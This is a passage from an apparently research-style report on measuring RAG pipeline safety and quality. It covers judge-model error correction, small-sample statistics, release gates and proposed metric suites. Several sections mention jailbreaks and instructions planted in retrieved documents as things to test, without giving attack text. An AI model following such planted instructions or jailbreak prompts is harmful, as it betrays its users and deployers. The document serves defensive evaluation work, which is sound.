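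Another limitation is that the card discloses differences but doesn't remove them. Two vendors can fill it in honestly and still have results that nobody can rank, because one allowed the attacker five texts and the other allowed 50. Removing the differences would take a shared test harness that accepts any attack and any defence. Xu and colleagues outline one with six stages, from the outside sources to the final response, but they have published a specification, not working software. Until someone builds it, each team will have to write its own version, and the versions may differ in ways that the card doesn't record.

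## How far can automated judges and small test sets be trusted?

Most of the scores described so far come from a judge model's labels on a few hundred answers. Such a score can be wrong because the judge mislabels answers or because the questions happen to be easier or harder than usual. Adding questions reduces only the second kind of error.

### How a judge's mistakes change a rate

A safety judge can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it passes. The rate it reports is

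$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

In a hypothetical example, 100 of a pipeline's 1,000 responses are unsafe, so the true rate is 10 percent. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 80 of the unsafe responses and 90 of the 900 safe ones, for a measured rate of 17 percent. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 60 unsafe responses and 45 safe ones, for a measured rate of 10.5 percent.

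The judge's 10.5 percent is close to the true rate only because its 45 false alarms roughly offset the 40 unsafe responses it missed. On a pipeline with a true rate of 2 percent, the same judge would report 6.1 percent, and on one with a true rate of 30 percent, it would report 21.5 percent.

If the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

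Both judges' figures then come out at exactly 10 percent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated tests with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones, and calculated 95 percent intervals, which should contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated tests. At all but a few true rates, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

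The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to whether a response is unsafe. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, and the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, based on human labels. Suppose people label 200 random responses from the pipeline with the 10 percent rate and find 20 unsafe ones. If the tester uses those labels to correct the judge with a J of 0.7, the result is 10 percent, give or take 6.2 points, no matter how many responses the judge labels. Using the human labels alone gives the same 10 percent with a smaller margin of 4.2 points.

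According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of response must be right at least 85 percent of the time before this correction can beat human labels alone. At a true rate of 10 percent, it must be right about 93 percent of the time. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. None was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

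### When the judge errs more on one pipeline

Measuring a judge's error rates on one pipeline and using them to correct the scores of others saves on expensive human labels, but it can distort a comparison more than leaving the scores uncorrected. Suppose pipelines A and B both have a true unsafe-response rate of 10 percent, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 on both. B quotes more offensive sources, which lowers the judge's specificity from 0.9 on A to 0.8 on B. The judge then reports 17 percent for A and 26 percent for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 10 and 22.9 percent, which widens the false gap from 9 points to almost 13.

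*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which the correction widened a lead that the judge had given to the wrong model. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates increased that deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

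Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason to distrust a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove the correction is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero and the models were nearly tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

Even when automated judges agree closely with human labels, significance tests on their scores can find differences that don't exist. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) applied standard tests directly to judges' scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa lowered the risk but did not eliminate it.

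Kappa measures how many mistakes a judge makes, but not whether it makes them equally often on the pipelines being compared. A judge that makes more mistakes on one pipeline can report a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two pipelines both have a true rate of 10 percent, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on both, but a specificity of 0.99 on one and 0.97 on the other. Its kappa against human labels is about 0.88, yet it reports rates of 10.4 and 12.2 percent. With 5,000 responses from each pipeline, a standard test finds this difference significant.

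### What a small human-labelled sample adds

Prediction-powered inference combines many judge labels with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the pipeline's responses, and the tester calculates

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's rate on all responses} + (\text{human rate} - \text{judge's rate})_{\text{on the sample}}$$

Suppose the judge flags 17 percent of all responses. In a sample of 200, it flags 40 (20 percent), while people find 23 of the 200 unsafe (11.5 percent). The estimated share of all responses that are unsafe is $17 + (11.5 - 20) = 8.5$ percent. This is lower than the human figure because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all responses, which suggests that the sample contained an unusually high share of unsafe responses.

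A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's contribution, with the weight shrinking toward zero if the judge is useless. For the pipeline with the 10 percent rate and the judge with a J of 0.7, PPI++ narrows the margin of error with 200 human labels from 4.2 points to about 3.4. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 90 more of them.

This saving is modest and depends on the judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the squared correlation between judge and human labels should be at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judge in the example has 0.31. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a judge's raw rate was off by about 13 points on R-Judge, a set of labelled records of AI agents' actions. The corrected intervals were valid and 16 to 20 percent narrower than those from human labels alone.

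Studies of RAG are less encouraging. *The RAT* (2026) added labels from gpt-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled samples and found that even a large number of these labels could not replace a modest amount of human annotation, because the judge produced too many false positives. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), a French study of RAG for due diligence, concludes that the method is worthwhile only when the judge agrees very closely with people. Writing a good enough prompt for the judge can take longer than another session of labelling.

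Lee and colleagues and Fiedler reach different but compatible conclusions about which correction is more robust, because they make different assumptions about the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues assume that these rates stay constant. They show that prediction-powered inference then becomes biased if the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the test set, while the Rogan-Gladen formula does not. Fiedler studied what happens when the judge's error rates change, and found that PPI++ did better in comparisons. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though its estimate of a 14.9-point lead was too high. A tester who can label a random sample from each pipeline should use PPI++. One who has only an old labelled set needs the Rogan-Gladen formula and some evidence that the judge errs equally on both pipelines.

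*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies prediction-powered inference to RAG evaluation. A language model writes questions and answers from the pipeline's own documents, and ARES drops any question that fails to retrieve the passage it came from. It adds bad examples, such as unrelated passages and contradictory answers, and trains three small judges, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. The judges label the pipeline's output, and prediction-powered inference corrects the totals using at least 150 human-labelled examples.

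The correction can produce an accurate overall estimate even when the judge is weak. On one set of dialogue answers, the faithfulness judge was right only 62.5 percent of the time, but ARES estimated that 47.8 percent of the answers were faithful, close to the true figure of 45.8 percent. The correction doesn't change the judge's labels on individual answers, which remain too unreliable to identify the unfaithful ones.

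On ten real pipelines, the ARES intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, so they often can't separate pipelines that are only two or three points apart. The judges also failed to transfer to other languages or to computer code. In a separate test on nine artificial pipelines, ARES used 300 human labels in total, compared with 1,350 for labelling a sample from each, but this reduction relies on sharing the labels across pipelines. Saad-Falcon and colleagues made the artificial pipelines by mixing good and bad examples in different proportions, so the judge had little reason to err more on one than another, but its errors may vary more across real pipelines.

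### The AGO quality gate

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes how Protom Group, an IT consulting firm, decides whether a new version of a client's pipeline is ready for release. Zeloni and colleagues tested two judges on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, retrieved documents and answers. Both judges scored the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each of 12 datasets, for adherence (faithfulness).

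They report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. Here it is the probability that the judge scores a faithful answer higher than an unfaithful one. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

OpenAI's gpt-4o reached 0.783 (95 percent interval 0.756 to 0.807), while the cheaper gpt-4.1-nano reached only 0.603 (0.570 to 0.634). Every gpt-4.1-nano response was in the right format and came with a plausible explanation, so the problem wasn't visible in its output. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in RAGBench's labels, which were written by language models and calibrated against human ones.

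Even gpt-4o was much better on some subjects than others. The table also shows how well its pass-or-fail verdicts, with a pass mark of 0.8, correlated with the labels.

| Dataset | AUROC | Correlation at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (expertqa) | 0.883 | 0.572 |
| Web searches (msmarco) | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| Car manual (delucionqa) | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| Electronics manuals (emanual) | 0.630 | 0.040 |
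| Legal contracts (cuad) | 0.620 | 0.199 |

With only 100 answers per dataset, the lowest AUROC values could easily be off by 0.1, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between contracts and expert questions. On the car manual, gpt-4o ranked answers well but the pass mark was in the wrong place, so moving it should help. Changing the pass mark would not fix the results on the electronics manuals, because gpt-4o could barely tell good answers from bad ones there.

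Protom requires an automated judge to be tested against human labels from the client's field before it can influence a release. Thirty cases are enough for a rough check and 100 for real decisions. At least 30 percent of the cases must belong to the rarer class, and some must be borderline. Two people label every case independently, and their agreement with each other is the upper limit for the judge's agreement with them. At first, a new judge can only send answers to human review. It can block a release once the interval estimate of its agreement with the human labels meets preset limits for its lower bound and width.

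These rules are much stricter than common practice, but 100 cases still give only a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. If 30 of them are unfaithful and the judge flags 24 of those, its sensitivity is 0.8, give or take 0.14. A deliberately balanced set suits the Rogan-Gladen formula but not prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample of the pipeline's output.

The gate then gives every answer, and the whole test run, one of four outcomes.

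| Outcome | One answer | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Not evaluable | no check produced a result | every answer is not evaluable |
| Block | fails a critical check, such as one for leaked personal data | at least one answer is blocked |
| Manual review | fails a less serious check | no answer is blocked, but at least one needs review or is not evaluable |
| Promote | fails no check that counts | every answer passes |

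With the "not evaluable" outcome, missing data doesn't count as a good or bad result. If a judge returns a malformed score, the answer goes to manual review instead of getting a zero.

A run gets "promote" only if every answer passes, so one false alarm blocks it. If a judge had a 1 percent chance of wrongly failing each answer, a pipeline that gave 100 perfect answers would pass 37 percent of the time. At 10 percent, it would pass about once in 38,000 runs. With a judge like gpt-4o, the gate in practice selects answers for people to read.

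Protom also compares the new version's pass rate with the old one's. It first assumes that every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, then updates this with the results. After $k$ passes in $n$ answers, the plausible pass rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + k$ and $1 + n - k$. For 18 passes out of 20, the 95 percent interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent. Protom does this for each category of question, combines the categories, and calculates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points lower. It blocks the release if that probability is at least 80 percent, and sends the release to review if the probability is at least 50 percent, or 40 percent in a stricter profile.

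Zeloni and colleagues simulated the stricter profile against a simple rule that promotes any version whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points lower. With 200 answers per version, the results were:

| True change in pass rate | Simple rule promotes | Gate promotes | Gate sends to review | Gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
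| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The gate is an improvement, but it still promoted more than a fifth of the worse versions, and with 20 answers it promoted a third. In some cases, the profile with the 50 percent threshold did no better than the simple rule. The simulation treated every pass or fail as correct, so these figures don't account for the judge's mistakes.

### Are newer judges better?

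The two judges in the AGO study, gpt-4o (2024) and gpt-4.1-nano (2025), are old. The best recent figures come from a different task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether two peer reviewers had made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). A safety judge that accurate would report a rate of 11.6 percent when the true rate was 10 percent, a much smaller distortion than in the worked examples.

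Evidence from a working RAG system is more limited. In *RAGAL* (2026), GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, judged the answers of a technical support assistant at a government agency. A person checked 21 of its verdicts and found about 76 percent sound. With so few verdicts, the true share could be anywhere from about 55 to 89 percent. In one case, the judge failed an answer that matched the real solution almost word for word.

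*Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) selected GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7 as judges for RAG, partly because they agreed with the consensus of the judges it tried. This is a risky standard, because it rewards a judge for making the same mistakes as most of the others. Newer judges are probably better on average, but a tester still has to measure their error rates on the pipeline being tested.

### How many questions are enough?

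Sampling error would remain even with a perfect judge. Suppose pipeline A gives unsafe responses to 4 percent of 346 questions, and pipeline B to 6 percent of another 346. (RAG-Safety-Bench's balanced set has 346 questions.) The 95 percent interval for the difference is

$$2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 96}{346} + \frac{6 \times 94}{346}} \approx 2 \pm 3.2 \text{ points}$$

So B could be anywhere from 5.2 points worse than A to 1.2 points better. The tester would need about 1,860 questions for each pipeline to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

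A pipeline can get a perfect score on a small test set and still produce unsafe responses. One that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 trials in a row, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Zero failures in 300 trials is therefore still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 percent. If the judge catches only 60 percent of unsafe responses, the true rate could be about 1.7 percent.

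When a test has no failures, the interval formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws questions from the test set, has the same problem, since every redraw also has no failures. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly all simulations with fewer than 100 items, and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. For zero failures in 300 questions, the Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 1.3 percent.

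These calculations assume that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. RAG test sets often do the same, and one badly cut chunk can spoil every answer that depends on it. In the extreme case, if 300 questions came from 60 documents and the five on each document always passed or failed together, the test would have only 60 independent results. Zero failures would then still be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 5 percent.

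### Testing both pipelines on the same questions

Giving both pipelines the same questions can narrow the interval at no extra cost. Some questions are likely to cause trouble for any pipeline, and a paired test cancels that shared difficulty. Suppose A and B answer the same 346 questions with these results:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 323 | 9 |
| A unsafe | 2 | 12 |

A has 14 unsafe responses and B has 21, again about 4 and 6 percent. Only the 11 questions on which they differ affect the paired comparison. The difference is still 2 points, but pairing the results by question reduces the margin of error from 3.2 points to 1.9, so the interval no longer includes zero. If A and B had failed on unrelated questions, pairing would have barely reduced the margin.

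With only eleven questions, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur 6.5 percent of the time if the pipelines were equally safe, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. The mid-p version of this test, which Arawjo recommends for small paired sets, counts the observed split at half weight and gives 3.9 percent. When the choice of test decides whether a result is significant, the tester should collect more data. Comparing many pipelines at once also needs extra caution, because eight pipelines make 28 pairs, and the 5 percent standard would produce 1.4 false differences on average even if all eight were equally good.

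The AGO gate runs both versions on the same questions but treats the runs as independent instead of pairing them. Zeloni and colleagues defend this as cautious because it sends more releases to review, and they list pairing as future work.

### Family ties and silent updates

A language-model judge may favour answers from its own family of models. Arawjo lists this as a known bias, along with a preference for long or confident answers. Favouring its own family would matter in RAG whenever the judge and a pipeline's generator come from the same vendor, because the judge's error rates would then differ between pipelines.

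Fiedler's study includes a small test of whether judges favor models from their own family, because one of his judges, Gemma 4 31B, comes from the same family as Gemma 3. It scored Gemma 3 behind Qwen by 3.8 points in mathematics and 11.5 in biology, although Gemma 3 was slightly ahead in both. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either model, scored Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 12.7. The Gemma judge's gaps were only about a point smaller, which is well within the margin of error. The test covers one pair of models on questions with fixed answers, and a family preference might be stronger where style counts. Averaging several judges doesn't reliably remove bias, since Arawjo shows a false finding that remained after averaging. Human labels on a random sample from each pipeline can correct for the bias whatever its cause.

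Hosted judges can also change between two tests. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and an update raises its specificity from 0.9 to 0.95. For a pipeline with a true unsafe-response rate of 10 percent, the measured rate would fall from 17 to 12.5 percent even if the pipeline stayed the same. Such shifts can be much larger. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, the number of prompts scored as toxic in one test set fell by roughly half.

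Protom ties each validation report to the exact model, instructions and pass mark, and requires a new validation when any of them changes. Zeloni and colleagues adopt this rule because hosted models change without notice, but it only works if the tester knows about the change. Testers can check for silent changes by running the judge on a fixed set of human-labelled answers before every evaluation. The labels stay valid when the judge changes, so repeating the check needs only computing time. A judge with downloadable weights avoids the problem, and the agency behind *RAGAL* runs its judge on its own hardware.

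## Which common metric sets have been proposed, and can they yield one ranking?

Even if buyers could trust every judge, they couldn't compare a vendor that reports only faithfulness with one that reports only attack success. Researchers, consortia and public bodies have therefore proposed common sets of metrics. The broadest sets leave the most for testers to decide, while sets with fixed tests cover only a few of the risks.

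### Secure-RAG

Of the proposed metric sets, Secure-RAG comes closest to covering the whole subject. *Building a Security and Reliability Evaluation Suite for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Roy and Roy, 2025) proposes this suite of seven dimensions because tools such as Ragas, TruLens and DeepEval each cover only some of the properties that matter and often treat security and calibration as extras.

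| Dimension | Some of the metrics | What the tester must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | exact match, F1, faithfulness | reference answers, judge |
| Hallucination | rate of unsupported statements, citation accuracy | unit counted, judge |
| Adversarial robustness | attack success rate for injected instructions, jailbreaks and poisoned documents | attacker's access and budget |
| Bias and fairness | share of biased completions, accuracy by subgroup | groups, acceptable gap |
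| Toxicity | share of outputs above a toxicity threshold | classifier, threshold |
| Security and privacy | refusal to reveal planted confidential records or to write malware | number of attempts, what counts as a leak |
| Calibration and abstention | accuracy at each level of coverage, abstention on unanswerable questions | source of the confidence score, cut-off |

Three monitors collect the scores. The query monitor checks the user's question for signs of attack, the retriever monitor scores the retrieved documents for relevance and completeness, and the output monitor checks the answer for support, toxicity, bias and policy violations. An optional module can then use these signals to decide whether to deliver the answer, attach a warning or abstain.

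Roy and Roy illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Fantasia?", which has no answer because the country is fictional. The query monitor doesn't flag the question, and the retriever finds nothing relevant. The suite records a wrong answer and a hallucination if the generator replies "Fantasia City", and correct behaviour if it replies that it isn't sure.

Two testers who followed the preprint could get very different numbers for the same pipeline, even though its abstract describes the metrics as standardized. To assess calibration, for example, a tester may ask the model how confident it is or measure how much its answers vary over repeated runs. Zhou and colleagues got very different results from these two methods.

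Some of the definitions also conflict with those used by other tools. Roy and Roy define context precision as the fraction of an answer's content that the context supports, which other tools call faithfulness. Another metric in their preprint measures how much an answer changes when the tester adds distracting passages. They treat a small change as a sign that the model relies too much on its training, but a model that correctly ignores the distracting passages would also barely change its answer, so a small change could be good or bad.

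The query monitor creates another problem because it can block questions as well as observe them. In Roy and Roy's trial, it stopped malicious instructions that users typed into their questions. A pipeline would therefore look more secure when tested with the monitor on, so a report would have to state whether it was on.

The trial compared a permissive pipeline, a cautious one that abstained more often, and a simple one that only extracted passages. Roy and Roy describe the results without giving scores. Malicious instructions hidden in retrieved passages still influenced the answers. Abstaining at low confidence reduced unsupported claims, but the pipeline then answered fewer questions. This drop is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of better reliability "without sacrificing utility".

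The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its latest version as of January 2026 was the second, dated 15 October 2025. Roy and Roy list open-sourcing the suite as future work, whereas *A System for Comprehensive Assessment of RAG Frameworks* came with its code. Secure-RAG is a useful checklist of what to test, but it isn't yet a standard because nobody outside the project can reproduce a score with it.

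### HELM Safety

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) took a narrower approach in *HELM Safety*. They picked five existing safety benchmarks and looked for published results for 24 language models. Only 17 of the 120 model-benchmark pairs had a result for the current version of the model, and 16 models had no such result on any benchmark. They also cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to test leading models by March 2024.

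To fill the gaps, the team published results for all 24 models on the same five benchmarks, so developers couldn't leave out tests on which their models did poorly. The benchmarks cover social bias, plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attacks by human and automated testers, and harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

HELM Safety shows that a third party can standardize reporting without waiting for vendors to agree. But its five benchmarks test models without a retriever. Retrieval can make a model much less safe, so the scores are a poor guide to the safety of RAG pipelines.

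### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate turns its results into a grade. The official test has 12,000 prompts per language, which are kept private to make it harder for developers to train on them. MLCommons publishes another 12,000 for practice. A tuned group of evaluator models flags responses that break the rules, and the grade depends on how the share of violations compares with that of a reference system. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference system broke the rules in 2 percent of its responses, an invented figure.

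| Grade | Violating responses | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than half the reference rate | 0.1–1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1–3% |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times | 3–6% |
| Poor | more than 3 times | over 6% |

A grade has the advantage of being, in the words of MLCommons founder Peter Mattson, "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with" (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024).

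The grades lose some information. In the example, systems with violation rates of 1.1 and 2.9 percent would both get "Good", although the second breaks the rules more than twice as often. The grades also depend on the reference, which MLCommons derives from two "accessible" systems. If a later edition used safer reference systems, an unchanged product could drop a grade. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk, and that the results are substantially uncertain because of the choice of prompts, evaluator errors and variation in the responses.

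A bigger problem for RAG is that a pipeline can be unsafe even if its underlying model has a good grade. An and colleagues found an increase from 0.3 to 9.2 percent for Llama-3-8B, which would take a model from "Very Good" to "Poor" on the invented scale above. They used different questions and a different judge, so this doesn't predict a real grade, but it suggests that builders should test the finished pipeline.

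MLCommons also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its main metric, the resilience gap, is the share of acceptable responses under normal conditions minus the share under attack, with the same evaluators for both. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all did worse under attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes the same pattern in several frontier models that had been rated "Good" or "Very Good".

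The resilience gap can mislead if a vendor publishes it alone. Suppose one model's acceptable responses fall from 99 to 89 percent under attack, and another's fall from 80 to 75 percent. The second model has the smaller gap (5 points versus 10) but gives more than twice as many unacceptable responses under attack. The benchmark applies its attacks to the user's prompt, so it also doesn't test whether a pipeline would follow instructions planted in a document.

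MLCommons aimed to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

### Singapore's starter kit

Singapore's guidance applies to whole applications, which makes it more useful for RAG than a test of models alone. Version 1.0 of IMDA's starter kit dates from January 2026 and was still current in August. It draws on an assurance pilot in which, according to TechNode Global, 16 specialist testing firms worked with 17 companies that had deployed generative AI in ten industries. The companies found it hard to turn general risks into tests for a specific situation, and a release on PR Newswire recommends involving subject experts throughout. The AI Verify Foundation, the IMDA subsidiary that runs the follow-on programme, requires testers who want to join to be able to distinguish testing a model from testing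 an application.

IMDA recommends testing the complete application's output first and then its components. Component tests are useful even when the answers are right, because a pipeline can answer correctly after retrieving irrelevant documents. For RAG, the guidance suggests precision and recall for the retriever and a grounding (faithfulness) score for the generator. It also describes KnowOrNot, a tool that generates questions from the deployer's own documents, then removes the relevant information piece by piece to test whether the pipeline abstains or still tries to answer.

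However, most of this is a procedure for choosing metrics. Testers may score grounding as a yes or no for the whole answer or as the percentage of its statements that are grounded, and they may use DeepEval, an Amazon service, a Microsoft service or their own prompt. IMDA does list core benchmarks for some risks. It names AILuminate for content that is harmful or illegal "in Western context", and is developing its own benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia. It points to BIPIA for instructions planted in documents. It lists no benchmark for data leakage, because each application has access to different sensitive data.

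Scores from the same benchmark aren't always comparable, because different judges may have produced them. Moonshot, the open-source toolkit that accompanies IMDA's guidance, uses Llama Guard 2 to judge responses to AILuminate prompts unless the user substitutes another judge, while MLCommons uses its own group of evaluators. Guard models often disagree about which responses are unsafe, so a Moonshot result isn't equivalent to an official AILuminate grade, even if a vendor calls both "AILuminate results".

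The advice on sample size is also too optimistic for rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A pipeline that passes all 50 could still have a true failure rate of almost 6 percent, and one that passes all 200 could have a rate of about 1.5 percent. A footnote states that it takes roughly 10,000 prompts to detect a 0.01 percent failure rate with 99.99 percent confidence. The correct number is about 92,000, since

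$$n = \frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 92{,}000$$

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure is only 63 percent.

### NIST and ISO/IEC

IMDA aligns its guidance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the framework's profile for generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. These documents help an organization decide who is responsible for a risk and how to assess and record it. They don't set a RAG metric or a pass mark, so two companies could follow ISO/IEC 42001 equally well and have pipelines with very different error rates. NIST's January 2026 notice on benchmark evaluations is more relevant to metrics, but it concerns good testing practice and doesn't prescribe a particular test.

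Such standards can still make metrics more comparable by defining shared terms. MLCommons's definition of a jailbreak follows a forthcoming update to ISO/IEC 22989. MLCommons also designed its jailbreak benchmark to supply datasets, settings and run logs that an organization can use as evidence under ISO/IEC 42001.

None of these proposals is legally binding by itself. A customer could write one into a contract, or a regulator could adopt one. To produce comparable scores, the contract or regulation would need to specify much more than "test in line with IMDA's guidance".

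### What the proposals cover

The table compares the proposals on six properties. It also includes SafeRAG, by Liang and colleagues, and KE-Bench, by Qi and colleagues, two research benchmarks from the section on security. "Test" means the proposal supplies the test material and a scoring method. "Method" means it suggests metrics or tools and leaves the tester to choose at least some of the material, the judge or the pass mark.

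| Proposal | Factuality | Abstention | Harmful output | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-RAG | method | method | method | method | – | method |
| HELM Safety | – | – | test | – | – | – |
| AILuminate Safety | – | – | test | – | – | – |
| AILuminate Jailbreak (draft) | – | – | test, under attack | – | – | – |
| Singapore's starter kit | method | method | method | method | – | method |
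| SafeRAG | – | – | – | test | test | – |
| KE-Bench | – | – | – | – | – | test |

No proposal covers all six. Secure-RAG and Singapore's guidance cover five, but they offer only methods for these. Neither has a metric for attacks that make a pipeline refuse legitimate questions. The tests for harmful output don't involve documents. SafeRAG and KE-Bench are the two tests that do, but they cover only security.

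A tester could combine AILuminate, SafeRAG and KE-Bench to fill four of the columns. (The survey by Mu and colleagues also collects existing datasets and standards, with the aim of creating a unified benchmark for RAG security.) But the combination would test the pipeline on different documents for each property, or on no documents at all. Good scores for confidentiality on Enron's emails and for integrity on Chinese news wouldn't show that the pipeline could keep a hospital's files both secret and accurate. The security reporting card described earlier would show these differences, but it doesn't supply the missing tests.

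### Weighted scores

Suppose a tester does get scores that can be compared across two pipelines and wants to know which pipeline is better. In this invented example, each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Harmlessness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Attack resistance | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
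| Average with equal weights | 0.817 | 0.873 |

A wins if factuality has a weight of 0.6, and B wins if all three have the same weight. A is 0.10 ahead on factuality and, on average, 0.135 behind on the other two. If the other two share the remaining weight equally, the pipelines tie when

$$0.10\,w = 0.135\,(1 - w), \quad \text{so} \quad w \approx 0.574$$

Any vendor can therefore pick weights that suit its product and defend them as reasonable. B would rank first under about 76 percent of all possible sets of weights, but that doesn't settle the ranking, because a deployer whose documents no outsider can edit may have good reason to use weights from the other 24 percent.

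The ranking can also change while the weights stay the same. If nearly all pipelines score above 0.90 on harmlessness, a tester might stretch the scale so that 0.90 becomes 0 and 1.00 stays at 1. A would then score 0.5 on harmlessness and B 0.7. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B would win by 0.79 to 0.76. A weighted geometric mean also puts B ahead on the original scale, by 0.842 to 0.839. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so it penalizes a very low score more.

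A's lead of 0.006 is also far too small to be meaningful. If each score came from 346 questions and the two pipelines' results were independent, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference would be about 0.035. B's lead of 0.057 with equal weights would have a margin of about 0.029, so it would probably hold up if the test were repeated. Repeating the test would make the scores more certain but would not show which weights to use.

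Averages can also hide a dangerous weakness. If factuality has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness and attack resistance each have 0.2, one point of factuality offsets three points of attack resistance. A pipeline with perfect factuality and harmlessness but no attack resistance would score 0.80.

Some weights are hard to see because nobody chose them deliberately. The five HELM Safety benchmarks list 98,324 items, including 58,492 questions about social bias and only 100 plainly harmful requests. Pooling all the items would give the bias questions 59 percent of the weight and the harmful requests 0.1 percent, while averaging the five benchmark scores would give each set 20 percent. Overlapping metrics have a similar effect. In Secure-RAG, the "Fantasia City" answer counts against both factual accuracy and hallucination, so averaging the seven dimensions would penalize the same mistake twice.

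Composite scores can still be useful if the tester publishes the parts. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, combines six evaluations in its Decision Index and publishes the weight of each, along with a version number. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the index. Testers who publish a composite for pipelines would need to disclose at least this much, plus the scale and uncertainty of each score.

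### Minimum thresholds

Another approach is to set a minimum for each property and reject any pipeline that falls below any of them. Strong factuality then can't make up for weak attack resistance. If the minimums are 0.75 for factuality, 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.70 for attack resistance, only B passes. If they are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.50, only A passes. If they are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.70, both fail. The choice of minimums can therefore decide the winner, as the choice of weights can, but a deployer can often justify a minimum by the harm that a failure would cause.

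IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It describes two kinds. A hard gate applies to severe or illegal harm. For example, it allows no benchmark failures on known cases of terrorist content. A comparative threshold requires the application to do at least as well as a baseline, such as a human worker, a competing product, its previous version or the model it uses.

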